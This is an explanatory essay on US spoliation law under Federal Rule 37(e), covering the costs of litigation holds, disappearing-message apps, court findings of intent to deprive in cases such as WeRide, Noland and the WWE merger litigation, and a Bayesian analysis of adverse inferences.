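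The calculation assumes that no other copies exist, which is often untrue of email. Gross (2015), in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions*, points out that a deleted file normally stays on the computer's hard drive, where the user can't access it, and that backup tapes may contain another copy. Recovering either can be expensive, and some messaging services leave no copy to recover.

### Disappearing messages

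Apps such as Signal let users set messages to disappear soon after being sent or read. If the timer is set to an hour, a hold can save at most the previous hour's messages. It can preserve later messages only if the custodians turn the timer off or move their conversation to a system that keeps records.

On 26 January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforce US federal competition law, announced new wording on such tools for their standard documents. Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024), a law firm's briefing, attributes the change to concern that companies were failing to keep or hand over certain kinds of documents during investigations. The new wording applies to the agencies' letters asking companies to preserve evidence and to their "second requests" for more information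 about a proposed merger. It also applies to requests for voluntary access to information and to compulsory demands, including grand jury subpoenas in criminal cases.

The revised model for second requests expressly mentions "Collaborative Work Environments" and "Messaging Applications", according to another law firm's briefing, Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Update Preservation Obligation Guidance* (2024). The agencies gave Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples. They said their requests had long covered such messages, so the change mostly removed an excuse for not producing them. Manish Kumar, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance" and warned that failing to produce the messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

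The Justice Department has since moved the announcement to its web archive, where the page is marked as updated on 6 February 2025 and carries a general warning that archived information may be outdated. This does not mean that either agency has withdrawn the wording from its forms. Even if one had, the duty to preserve evidence would remain, because it does not depend on a form that lists particular apps.

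### The cost of keeping too much

Hubbard, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the first systematic attempt to measure the preservation costs that Adams and Keeling complain about. Between 2011 and early 2014 he collected questionnaires from 128 companies, with 18 to more than 100,000 employees, and interviewed some of the larger ones. About 79 per cent of the companies said preservation was a great or moderate burden.

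Hubbard estimated that holds cost the largest companies an average of more than $40 million a year. Most of that was ordinary employees' time. These companies had an average of 1,333 matters with active holds. Hubbard multiplied that by 185 employees per matter, three hours per employee each year and an hourly wage of $52.20, which comes to about $38.6 million. Specialist staff and software added about $2.5 million. For companies with up to 1,000 employees, he put the average cost of lost time at $12,528 a year.

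At the companies that supplied detailed records, 5 per cent of matters generated more than half of all hold notices. Companies also kept much data that nobody used. Among the 45 companies that could give a figure, lawyers processed and reviewed an average of 49 per cent of the preserved data. One large company had more than 5,000 people under a hold, but lawyers collected data from fewer than a tenth of them.

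Business groups used such figures to argue for a more lenient rule on sanctions. Some federal appeals courts allowed adverse inference instructions for careless losses, while others required bad faith. A company that could not predict where it would be sued had reason to prepare for the strictest court. If judges everywhere reserved the harshest sanctions for deliberate destruction, companies could safely keep less. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), a pro-business legal group, cited Hubbard's survey alongside complaints from General Electric and Ford. Campbell's committee accepted the basic argument. It reported that it had been "credibly informed" of over-preservation and made reducing the incentive to over-preserve one of the aims of the new Rule 37(e).

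In a letter to the rules committee, Hubbard (2014) promised much less than some of the rule's supporters did, calling the proposal a modest change that should have modest effects. He calculated that cutting preservation costs by even 3 per cent would save each of the largest companies at least $1 million a year. He expected little harm to litigants, because companies already kept a great deal of material that nobody ever examined.

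The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Hubbard acknowledged. The Civil Justice Reform Group, an organisation of senior lawyers at large corporations, commissioned the survey and paid him, though he said it had no control over the questions and no access to the responses. Companies chose whether to take part, so those with the most to complain about may have been more likely to answer. Only 14 per cent tracked the cost of their holds, and none had a precise figure for the hours employees spent on them. If the true average were one hour instead of three, the $38.6 million would fall to about $12.9 million. This is possible because many people who receive a mass notice may have to do little more than read it. But a lawyer for Exxon Mobil estimated that its employees spent ten minutes a day on all their holds combined, which Hubbard considered higher than his own assumption.

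The figures on unused data also support the lenient rule less than they first appear to. A company has to preserve records before it knows exactly what its opponent will allege, so some will turn out to be irrelevant. Hubbard conceded that the gap between what companies kept and what they used did not prove that they had kept too much. His main evidence of over-preservation came from interviews with companies, which stood to gain from a more lenient rule. He also measured only the costs to companies of keeping records, not the harm to their opponents when records disappear.

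Opponents of the proposed rules made related criticisms during the public consultation. Stephen Burbank, a law professor, urged the committee to prefer reliable data to "self-serving assertions or cosmic anecdotes". He was criticising the campaign in favour of the whole package of amendments, not Hubbard's survey in particular. Patrick Malone, whose comment resembled dozens of others, said that the threat of an adverse inference helped keep parties honest and that the amendment would reward wrongdoing.

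The survey is reasonable evidence that holds are expensive for very large companies and that a small number of disputes cause much of the expense. It is much weaker evidence of how much a lenient rule would save. Its estimate is based on employees' time, so it does not transfer easily to a company that has to store vast numbers of machine-generated logs. OpenAI later gave its own estimates of that kind of burden. Gross doubted that the amendment would end over-preservation, arguing that judges could still use their inherent powers to punish careless losses and that a company might face courts applying different standards.

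## Rule 37(e) step by step

Before December 2015, the penalty for carelessly losing an email depended on where in the United States the lawsuit was. Each federal appeals court sets the law for the trial courts in its region, which is called a circuit. *Rule 37(e)* reports that negligence could be enough for an adverse inference in the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and in at least one situation in the D.C. Circuit. Other circuits required bad faith.

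The committee's main target was FindLaw's *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, a contract case. Residential Funding had promised its opponent, DeGeorge, emails from its backup tapes, but it produced none from October to December 1998, the months that mattered most. It handed over the tapes themselves three days before trial and at first refused to answer technical questions about them. Within four days, DeGeorge's contractor found 950,000 emails on the November and December tapes. DeGeorge asked the judge to tell jurors to presume that the missing emails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. Judge Arterton refused because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

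In 2002 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, sent the question of sanctions back to her and held that ordinary negligence could justify such an instruction. The court reasoned that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence", as quoted in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's briefing *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*.

A "safe harbour" added to the federal rules in 2006 was meant to protect companies. Absent exceptional circumstances, judges could not impose sanctions "under these rules" for losses caused by the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. The committee notes from 2006 and 2015, which the legal website e-Discovery Team reprints with the rule, show why this had little effect. Judges could still punish a loss under their inherent power, the authority courts have to manage their own proceedings without a written rule. Good faith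 could also require a company to interrupt routine deletion once it had a duty to preserve, so a company that let deletion continue could lose the protection.

*Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), another article in *Judicature*, calls the committee's first proposed replacement, from 2013, a "flawed attempt to over-think the process". The version that took effect in December 2015 is much shorter.

### Six questions for the judge

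| Question | Key words of the rule | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to keep the information? | "should have been preserved in the anticipation or conduct of litigation" | The rule gives no remedy |
| Has the information gone? | "is lost" | The rule gives no remedy |
| Did the party take too little care? | "failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it" | The rule gives no remedy |
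| Is there no substitute? | "cannot be restored or replaced through additional discovery" | The rule gives no remedy |
| Did the loss harm the opponent's case? | "prejudice to another party from loss of the information" | No curative measures under (e)(1) |
| Did the party mean to keep the information from its opponent? | "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" | No severe sanctions under (e)(2) |

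The duty is the common-law one, whose starting date is disputed. It is usually easier to decide whether the information is lost. The committee pointed out that electronic records often exist in several places, so a loss from one of them may do no harm. *Rule 37(e)* describes an odd consequence of this. A party that tries to destroy its emails escapes the rule if someone else has copies, because nothing has been lost. A judge would have to punish the attempt on other grounds, such as disobeying an order.

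The test for reasonable steps is objective, so the party's motives do not matter at this point. Part of the old safe harbour survives, since the judge may still consider whether a system was running routinely and in good faith. The committee also recognised that a careful party might be unable to prevent losses caused by events such as a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malicious software attack. Even then, a judge may need to ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it.

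If the party did not take reasonable steps, the committee wanted judges to look next for a substitute for the lost information. They can order a search of backup tapes that would normally be too expensive to read, or decide who pays for it. The effort should match the importance of the information, and if the search succeeds, "no further measures should be taken". *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes one early case in which the judge ordered more discovery, paid for by the party accused of the loss, before deciding whether anything was irreplaceable.

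Prejudice depends on how important the lost information was. The committee declined to assign the burden of proving it to either side. It thought that placing the burden on the party that didn't lose the information might be unfair when the contents were unknown, but reasonable when they were fairly evident or when plenty of other evidence had survived. EDRM's *No Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Video* (2025) reports a case in which the defendants issued no litigation hold and lost a video, but were not sanctioned because the loss had not prejudiced their opponent.

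Once a judge finds prejudice, subdivision (e)(1) allows "measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These measures can still be serious. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes one case in which a party could not use an email at trial because it had lost data that might have shown the email was not authentic, and another in which the judge barred testimony about what people had seen on a missing stretch of videotape. Judges have also ordered parties to pay the cost of the sanctions motion. However, the committee warned against using (e)(1) to reach the same result as a severe sanction, for example by barring all evidence on a party's only defence.

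As a curative measure, the judge can also let both sides tell the jury about the loss and instruct jurors to weigh it with the other evidence. An instruction that invites jurors to draw an adverse inference falls under (e)(2). Jurors may not notice the difference. One judge in an airline price-fixing case refused to let the jury hear about lost records at all, to keep the trial from becoming one about discovery abuses.

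Under subdivision (e)(2), the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must make the same presumption, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment. The opponent does not have to prove prejudice separately, because the committee reasoned that someone who destroys evidence to keep it from an opponent probably expected it to help that opponent. But a finding of intent does not oblige the judge to impose any of these sanctions. The committee wrote that "the remedy should fit the wrong" and that lesser measures were preferable if they would repair the damage.

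### One loss, three states of mind

Suppose the dismissed sales manager's supervisor discussed her with a human resources officer on the company's chat system, which deletes messages after 30 days. Her lawyer's letter arrives on 1 March, and by 1 May the system has deleted every message sent before the letter arrived. No other copy exists, and the messages were probably about why she was dismissed.

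In the careless version, the company's lawyer asks the IT department on 1 March to suspend deletion, but a technician changes the settings for the wrong employee, who has the same surname. If the lawyer had checked, a judge might decide that the company took reasonable steps and that the plaintiff has no remedy under the rule. But nobody checked for two months, so the judge finds that the steps were not reasonable. The judge also finds that the loss harmed the plaintiff's case. The judge might let her tell the jury that the messages existed and vanished, and stop the supervisor from testifying that the messages discussed only her sales figures. The judge cannot tell jurors to presume that the messages mentioned her age.

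Now suppose the lawyer is reckless. He knows about the 30-day limit, and the IT department asks him twice whether to suspend deletion, but he thinks the claim is weak and never replies. His conduct is much worse, and a judge may be more willing to find prejudice, but the available measures are the same as in the careless version. Before 2015, a judge in New York could have given an adverse inference instruction in both cases.

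In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled on a reckless loss of evidence. Daniel Gregory had sued over a probation officer's use of force in a car park, and Montana's system automatically deleted the surveillance footage. The trial judge found the state reckless, according to *Significant Sanctions Ruling by the Ninth Circuit Rejects Inherent Authority*, a briefing by the law firm Winston & Strawn. The judge's sanction settled an issue conclusively against the defence. The appeals court overturned it because, as *Gregory v. State of Montana* (2024) explains, such a sanction requires intent to deprive. A lesser remedy was still possible without a finding of intent in *Perez v. Molina* (2025), another suit alleging unreasonable force, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The judge there found that the defendants had failed to take reasonable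 steps to preserve footage and that its loss prejudiced the plaintiff.

In the deliberate version, the supervisor reads the hold notice, deletes the conversation that evening, and asks the human resources officer to do the same. If they were acting within the scope of their jobs, courts generally treat their intent as the company's. The judge could then impose any of the four severe sanctions, and could also add a financial penalty. After a senior executive at the headset maker Plantronics deleted large numbers of emails, for example, a court ordered the company to pay $3 million plus its opponent's costs. If the lawyer had copied the chats before sending the notice, nothing would be lost and Rule 37(e) would not apply, even though the supervisor's intent would be the same.

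### Inferring intent from the circumstances

The rule's severe sanctions require intent to keep the information from another party, not just intent to destroy it. An IT manager who wipes a laptop because its lease has ended knowingly destroys the data, but not to keep it from anyone. The Second Circuit held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that acting "negligently or knowingly" is not enough for these sanctions. *Amended Rule 37(e)* suggests that the 2015 rule might even have prevented Judge Scheindlin's instruction in *Zubulake V*, because she relied on a finding that UBS employees had deleted emails wilfully.

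People rarely admit to this kind of purpose, so judges usually infer it from what a person did and when. A clear example is *FTC v. Noland*, decided by the federal district court in Arizona in 2021. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating James Noland's company, Success By Health, which sold coffee and supplements through a network of affiliates. The agency later called it an illegal pyramid scheme. In May 2019, Noland's bank accidentally sent him a copy of the agency's subpoena. The next day he invited his fellow executives to install the encrypted app Signal, and they appear to have set it to delete their messages automatically.

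The executives' previous WhatsApp group contained 7,507 messages, all but two of them posted by the end of the day Noland sent the invitation. On 29 May the agency asked the company to suspend any routine destruction of records, and the court held that the duty to preserve began then at the latest. The agency sued in January 2020. At a deposition the next month, its lawyer asked Noland whether he used encrypted communications for the business, and he mentioned Verizon and WhatsApp but not Signal. In August, all four executives deleted the Signal app the day before they were due to hand over their phones for copying.

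The executives said they had moved to Signal because a former associate was hacking them, and had deleted the app to protect the names of people who were donating to their legal defence. The court found no documents from the time that mentioned hacking. The explanation about donors made little sense, because if the messages had already disappeared, the app held only contacts and call records, which would not show who had given money. The court called the timing of the switch "the most decisive factor" and presumed that the lost messages were unfavourable, whether the executives had lost them through automatic deletion or by removing the app.

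In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality*, a workplace discrimination case the Ninth Circuit decided in 2024, an apparent gap in the plaintiff's text messages counted against her. Messages her opponents obtained suggested that she had abruptly stopped writing to people she had been messaging almost daily. Sidley reports that the appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case because the trial judge had found that she intentionally deleted texts and coordinated with witnesses to do the same.

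Automatic deletion is harder to interpret, since someone may have forgotten about it, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still found intent in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive, Jing Wang, and former head of hardware, Kun Huang, of using its code at a rival, AllRide. In October 2018 AllRide showed a video of a car with abilities that WeRide's expert thought AllRide could not have developed independently so quickly. WeRide sued at the end of November. AllRide had set its email server to delete messages after 90 days, rather than archive them after two years, supposedly to save a few hundred dollars a month. It left that setting on until June 2019, although a court order in March had forbidden it to destroy relevant records.

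For each month up to February 2019, AllRide could find between 85 and 582 emails from its 15 custodians. From March, it could find at least 4,116 a month. The lost emails included weekly reports in which engineers named the files they had worked on. The reports would have helped settle whether the code AllRide later gave WeRide was the code that drove the car in the video. If AllRide had stopped deletion when the suit began, the emails from October would have survived.

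AllRide's employees gave inconsistent accounts, so a neutral investigator could not determine whether the company had chosen the 90-day setting to destroy evidence. Judge Davila therefore looked at everything the company had done. It had deleted accounts belonging to Wang and his wife, wiped the laptops of departing staff after the suit began, and started using disappearing messages after the court order. Davila concluded from this pattern that the destruction was intentional.

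His finding against Huang relied more on timing. After WeRide fired him for trying to recruit its staff, Huang searched online for the consequences of such recruiting and then erased a company laptop. He exchanged his own working laptop for a gift card at an Apple store on the day Wang received a warning letter from WeRide. He altered source code on his AllRide laptop within three days of the order forbidding it. Davila struck out the defences of Wang, Huang and AllRide and entered default against them, which courts call terminating sanctions. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020) reports that the companies then settled.

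### How certain, and who decides

Richard Hoffer could not prove a comparable pattern. He sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, alleging excessive force during his 2016 arrest. One officer, Trevor Goff, testified that he had used his taser on Hoffer twice and that each use produced a video, but the first video had "somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer holding a USB drive and heard her say that it showed "everything that we did and nothing that he did". The trial judge was not convinced that the first video had ever existed, and he thought officers planning a cover-up would have been unlikely to testify to two uses of the taser. He refused to give an adverse inference instruction, and the jury found for the officers.

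In February 2025 the Second Circuit upheld that decision. Some of its rulings since 2015 had still referred to the looser *Residential Funding* test, so the court stated that the test no longer applied to lost electronic records. It joined the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits in requiring intent to deprive.

It also held that the party seeking sanctions need only prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent is more likely than not. Some trial judges in New York had required clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, because the sanctions are so severe. Judge Walker replied that courts reserve the higher standard for interests such as parental rights, and that proving a specific purpose is already difficult enough. The Seventh Circuit had reasoned similarly about dismissals. The Federal Circuit's *Micron* decision, however, required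 clear and convincing evidence for terminating sanctions. Davila noted this in *WeRide*, called the question close, and chose the lower standard.

Either the judge or the jury may decide whether a party had the necessary intent. In 2015, the paper *Rule 37(e)* predicted that the jury would decide intent once the judge determined that a reasonable jury could find it. Hoffer wanted a jury to decide, but the Second Circuit held that a trial judge may make the finding or leave it to the jury. In the latter case, the committee's note requires the judge to instruct jurors that they may draw the adverse inference only if they first find intent. In a 2023 case about non-electronic evidence, the Fifth Circuit instead held that a jury should resolve a genuine dispute over bad faith.

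### Broken orders and inherent power

A party that loses records after a judge has ordered it to keep them may also face sanctions under Rule 37(b), which does not require intent to deprive. Davila used both rules in *WeRide*. He treated the March order against destroying records as a discovery order because WeRide could inspect the evidence only if AllRide preserved it. Before ending a case under Rule 37(b), judges in the Ninth Circuit weigh five factors. The most important are usually the harm to the opponent and whether a milder sanction would work. Judges must also find "willfulness, fault, or bad faith". Willfulness requires only that the party had some notice, before it destroyed the records, that they might be relevant, which is much easier to prove than intent to deprive.

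An opponent who fears that evidence will be lost therefore has a good reason to ask for a preservation order early. If the company in the sales manager's case had ignored such an order, its lawyer's recklessness could have exposed it to the most severe sanctions. In practice, judges had been reluctant to impose severe sanctions under either rule, according to a New York Law Journal column that discussed *WeRide* as an exception.

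Inherent power is more controversial. The committee wrote that the new rule "forecloses reliance on inherent authority" to decide when judges may use certain measures. Magistrate judge James Francis nevertheless held in *CAT3* that the power had survived, according to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Puts Inherent Authority and Rule 37(e) Further Into Focus*, an article by the software company Everlaw. If he was right, a judge who could not find intent to deprive might still impose an equally severe sanction, as Gross had warned. Davila avoided the question because he had two other grounds for sanctions.

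In *Gregory*, the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 37(e)(2) displaces inherent power when a party fails to preserve electronic information. Winston & Strawn reads the decision as a strong signal that Rule 37(e) is now the only source of sanctions for such losses. This reading goes further than the court's point about inherent power and would cast doubt on using Rule 37(b) as Davila did. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, by contrast, notes that the committee did not claim to rule out other parts of Rule 37.

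Not every court has followed the change. By 2017, more than 60 decisions had ignored the new rule, often without explanation. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona called it "quite frustrating" that some lawyers and judges still did not know about the rule. In *Grant of Defendant's Summary Judgment Motion Led to Denial of Defendant's Sanctions*, Berman (2026) questions a court's passing reference to inherent authority in a case where it denied sanctions for another reason.

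### Does gross negligence escape too lightly?

The main criticism of Rule 37(e) is that a company can ignore repeated warnings, lose the most important records in a case and still avoid an adverse inference. The committee replied that losing information through negligence, even gross negligence, "does not logically support" the conclusion that it was damaging to the party that lost it. The information might have helped either side, and an adverse inference could sway the case in a way that the information never would have.

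The facts of *Residential Funding* support the committee. DeGeorge wanted the jury to presume that the missing emails would have disproved its opponent's case. Of the 4,000 emails that its contractor printed before the end of the trial, 30 were relevant and none appeared to damage Residential Funding. The 4,000 were a small part of the 950,000 on the tapes, but they suggest the presumption could easily have been false.

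The committee's reasoning is less convincing when the negligence is extreme. A company that expects its messages to clear it has a strong reason to save them, so indifference to their loss is at least weak evidence that they would not have helped. The committee also focuses mainly on consciousness of guilt and says little about fairness to the opponent, Adams's other justification for punishing spoliation. Under *Residential Funding*, the careless party bore the risk of lost evidence.

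The committee relied on curative measures to provide that fairness. These work if the opponent has enough other evidence to present a case, but work badly if the lost records were most of the proof. In *WeRide*, Davila thought that even an adverse inference instruction would be "far too mild" because WeRide would have had no evidence to answer AllRide's explanations. If AllRide had been only reckless and under no court order, Rule 37(e) would have limited Davila to measures milder than that instruction.

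The rule for physical evidence is stricter. Silvestri lost his case over the loss of a car, and the appeals court reasoned that dismissal can be necessary even without bad faith if the loss prevents the opponent from defending itself. *Residential Funding* also still applies to non-electronic evidence in the Second Circuit. The better argument for treating electronic records more leniently is the cost of preserving so many of them, although Hubbard's survey gives only limited support for the savings. The argument that electronic records are more likely to have surviving copies is weaker, because a judge considers sanctions only after finding that nothing can replace what was lost.

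Judges can reduce the problem by issuing preservation orders early and by inferring intent from suspicious conduct. The problem remains when records disappear before any order because the company failed to stop a deletion schedule it had set for ordinary reasons. Judge Donato faced the question of whether leaving automatic deletion running in those circumstances amounts to intent in the dispute over Google's chats.

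## What an adverse inference does and whether it deters

A judge who finds intent to deprive must still decide how severely to penalize the party responsible for the loss. There are two main reasons to impose an adverse inference. The first is that destroying a record suggests consciousness of guilt, which makes the destruction evidence of what the record contained. The second is deterrence, since a party gains an advantage by destroying a damaging record and a penalty can take that advantage away.

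The evidentiary and deterrent reasons for an adverse inference may call for very different penalties. If the purpose is evidentiary, the inference should be only as strong as the loss justifies, which may be very weak. To deter destruction, the inference may have to harm a party more than the record itself would have, because some destruction is never discovered.

### What the judge can tell the jury

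Suppose again that a company dismisses a sales manager and her supervisor deletes his chat about her. The mildest response is a curative measure that lets both sides tell jurors about the deletion, without suggesting what they should conclude from it.

Under a permissive inference, the judge tells jurors they may conclude that the messages would have hurt the company, but they can still believe the supervisor's explanation and ignore the loss. Under a mandatory inference, they must presume the messages were unfavourable. The federal rule allows either inference only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the messages' use in the litigation.

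Courts have sometimes required less for a permissive inference. *Court Orders Two Permissive Adverse Inferences at Trial* describes a court that thought gross negligence was enough. The people whose text messages had disappeared had agreed not to discuss legal claims electronically, and the court thought this suggested "a shared intent to keep incriminating facts out of evidence".

Even a mandatory inference does not decide the case. Jurors who presume that the supervisor's messages were unfavourable may still find that the company dismissed the sales manager for poor results. "Unfavourable" is also vague. It could describe a rude remark about her age or an admission that she was dismissed because of it, but the admission would nearly prove her case.

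Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, dealt with this problem by naming the facts he would presume. He sits in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court without juries. Shareholders of the wrestling company WWE had sued over its 2023 merger with the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a martial arts promoter owned by Endeavor. They claimed that WWE's controlling stockholder, Vince McMahon, had steered the sale to Endeavor because its chief executive, his friend Ari Emanuel, offered McMahon a continued role and help with a federal investigation into McMahon's alleged sexual misconduct.

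McMahon, WWE's president Nick Khan and three colleagues used Signal. WWE's lawyers sent them hold notices in June 2022 and January 2023 that made them responsible for stopping automatic deletion, but none of the five checked the app's settings. Four of them also changed the timers on particular chats, sometimes to an hour, which erased the existing messages and meant that new ones would soon be erased too.

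Delaware has its own Rule 37(e), which permits an adverse inference for recklessness as well as for intent. Its courts define recklessness here as conscious awareness of the risk that one's conduct may destroy evidence. Laster found that the five had been reckless "at a minimum", so he did not need to decide whether they meant to keep the messages from the shareholders. A federal judge would have had to find that they did before imposing sanctions as severe as his.

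The judge presumed five facts, including that Emanuel's promise of a continued role had influenced McMahon's decisions about the merger and that McMahon and Khan had worked with WWE's bankers to steer the process away from other bidders. According to POST Wrestling's *Vince McMahon and Nick Khan sanctioned by judge in WWE merger lawsuit*, he refused to presume two more, including that Khan had known about McMahon's negotiations with Endeavor in 2022.

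The defendants could still try to disprove the five facts at trial. Normally the shareholders would have had to prove them, and would have lost on any point where neither side had enough credible evidence. Laster put that burden on the defendants instead, because the Signal users had created the gap in the evidence. He also required the defendants' evidence to be clear and convincing, since the shareholders could not use the lost messages to challenge what witnesses said. He thought it unnecessary to go as far as an earlier Delaware judge, who had ruled that a man who destroyed evidence could not win any important factual point on his own word alone.

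Weingarten, in *WWE Sanctions Ruling Pins Down Spoliation Lesson*, calls this possibly the most carefully calibrated spoliation decision in recent memory and argues that lawyers in federal court should learn from it too. The drawback of this precision is that presuming Emanuel's promise influenced McMahon goes further than presuming the missing messages were unfavourable. It is a conclusion about what happened, which the messages might not have proved. Laster's main justification was fairness to the shareholders, which does not depend on knowing what the messages contained.

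### How much a missing record proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the loss of a record should change a juror's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the loss = odds before the loss × (chance of the loss if the record was damaging ÷ chance of the loss if it was harmless)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a juror, before hearing about the deletion, thinks there is a one in four chance that the supervisor's chat mentioned the sales manager's age, which is odds of 1 to 3. The juror also thinks the supervisor would delete such a chat 60 per cent of the time, but a harmless one only 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12, so the odds become 12 to 3, or 4 to 1. The juror should now think it 80 per cent likely that the chat mentioned her age.

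Automatic deletion weakens this conclusion because it removes harmless and damaging messages alike. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's system deleted the chat before the supervisor could, and that he otherwise behaves as before. A damaging chat would then disappear 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 52.5 per cent, so the ratio falls from 12 to about 1.5. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of automatic deletion.

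| Chance that the system deleted the chat first | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the chat mentioned her age |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 80% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 34% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 26% |
| 100% | 1 | 25% |

In the last row, the juror learns nothing from the missing chat, since it would have been deleted whatever it contained. Even a 10 per cent chance of automatic deletion makes the inference much weaker. The supervisor rarely deletes harmless chats, so as that chance rises, automatic deletion quickly becomes the most likely explanation for losing one.

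The table applies to a juror who knows only that the chat is gone. If a log shows that the supervisor deleted it himself, that rules out the system as the cause, and the ratio returns to 12. Evidence about how a message disappeared can therefore be valuable even if nobody can recover the message. In the WWE case, federal agents seized McMahon's phone and tablet in 2023 and later returned them. His own lawyers then commissioned or carried out a forensic analysis, which could not recover the chats but did identify the people in each one and any changes to its timer.

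The dates of the changes hurt the defendants. On 5 August 2022, the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information about McMahon's alleged misconduct, Khan set a chat with him to delete messages after an hour. McMahon's daughter Stephanie, then joint chief executive, did the same on 10 August, the day the three of them had lunch with Emanuel and discussed a possible deal. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Leaders Sanctioned for Deleting Signal Messages* (2026) recounts that during the sale process Khan sent McMahon the single word "Langis". When McMahon asked what it meant, Khan told him to read it backwards. Disguising Signal's name is harder to explain innocently than using the app, and Khan said at his deposition that he had no idea why he had written it that way.

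The defendants pointed out that TKO (the merged company) and Endeavor had together produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster called this "a denominator in search of a numerator", because nobody could know how many messages had disappeared. He also thought the number mattered less than which chats were deleted, since people who delete selectively probably remove the most revealing messages. McMahon argued that he would hardly have hidden on Signal what he and Emanuel discussed openly in meetings and voicemails. Laster replied that people who discuss something openly usually discuss it privately too.

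A party that leaves automatic deletion running after a hold notice is harder to judge, because the software treats all messages alike but the person who could stop it may know what they contain. If people ignore the notice 40 per cent of the time when their messages are damaging and 20 per cent of the time when they are harmless, the ratio is 2, and the juror's estimate rises only from 25 to 40 per cent. An accidental loss during a change of computer systems should barely change the estimate. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) describes a similar distinction in a suit between the timber company Resolute and Greenpeace. The magistrate judge imposed an adverse inference for failures that included leaving automatic deletion on in Skype, but no sanction for messages lost in a data migration.

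### Three federal cases from 2026

Judge Susan Illston found deliberate deletion in a suit led by federal employees' unions against the Trump administration. The unions were trying to stop the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) from declining to renew some staff members' jobs. Illston wrote in *Order re: Expedited Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's lawyer had given an account of the facts at a 3 March hearing that was "markedly different" from the sworn declaration of Karen Evans, then FEMA's acting head. Messages from the time might have shown which account was right.

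Eight days after the hearing, Evans shortened the deletion timer on one of her Signal chats about FEMA. Latchem (2026) reports in the newsletter PunchUp that staff had received a reminder to preserve messages the day before. Evans had also created a chat called FEMA 2.0 and set its messages to disappear after four weeks. She did not back up her messages until 25 April, long after the most relevant ones had disappeared, according to Burris in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*. Rothauser (2026), in *Judge Tells FEMA Officials To Preserve Signal Chats*, reported Illston's order to keep the messages on 6 May.

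On 11 September Illston held that Evans had acted with intent to deprive and that the unions were entitled to a presumption that the lost information was unfavourable to the government. Evans had been in charge of records preservation at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, and her lawyer had described her as more of an expert on Signal than anyone else in the courtroom. Her experience and expertise made it much less likely that she had lost the messages through ignorance.

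IBTimes UK's *Former DHS Aide 'Should Have Known Better,' Judge Says* (2026) reports that Illston reached a different finding about Joseph Guy, a former deputy chief of staff at the department. Guy had at least 26 Signal chats about FEMA on his personal phone. While under a court order to search the phone, he reinstalled Signal, which wiped them all. He said he had thought someone else was preserving the messages. Illston said this explanation "makes little sense", but a bad explanation does not always prove intent, and reinstalling an app is more ambiguous than shortening a timer.

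Burris concludes that the judge imposed no consequences on either official. The presumption was a consequence for the government, although it did not require Evans to pay anything. Naham, of the news site Law&Crime, reports that the unions had also asked Illston to exclude after-the-fact testimony that supported the government's story. They argued that they could not challenge such testimony without the messages.

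On the same day, Illston ruled against the administration over the staffing plan, describing a cut as "pulled from thin air", according to Raw Story's *Trump suffers lawsuit defeat after judge slams staffing plan* (2026). That ruling alone does not show that the presumption changed the outcome, since a judge may reject a poorly explained plan without inferring anything from missing messages.

Meta's case involved data that the company had not kept. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements that used his image to promote cryptocurrency investments. A 1996 US law generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Forrest hopes to get around that protection by showing that Meta itself alters advertisements, so the versions that users saw would be important evidence.

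Judge P. Casey Pitts sanctioned Meta on 10 August 2026 for destroying evidence, according to *Sancionan a Meta por destrucción de pruebas en un juicio* (2026), an AFP report in Ensegundos.do. Meta said it had never possessed the assembled advertisements because users' phones and computers put them together. Pitts relied instead on evidence from a Meta engineer, which indicated that the company could have kept the data and chose not to. He also did not believe Meta's claim that it had needed two years to discover the data in its own systems. But he found only gross negligence, and left the question of intent to the jury if the case reaches trial.

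If Meta discards display data for all its advertisements, the loss is weak evidence of what the data on Forrest's would have shown. Meta's implausible explanation strengthens the inference somewhat, because a company with nothing to hide has less reason to give one. Timing may be a bigger problem for Forrest, because Pitts will decide without a jury whether the 1996 law protects Meta, and a jury may never get to draw an inference.

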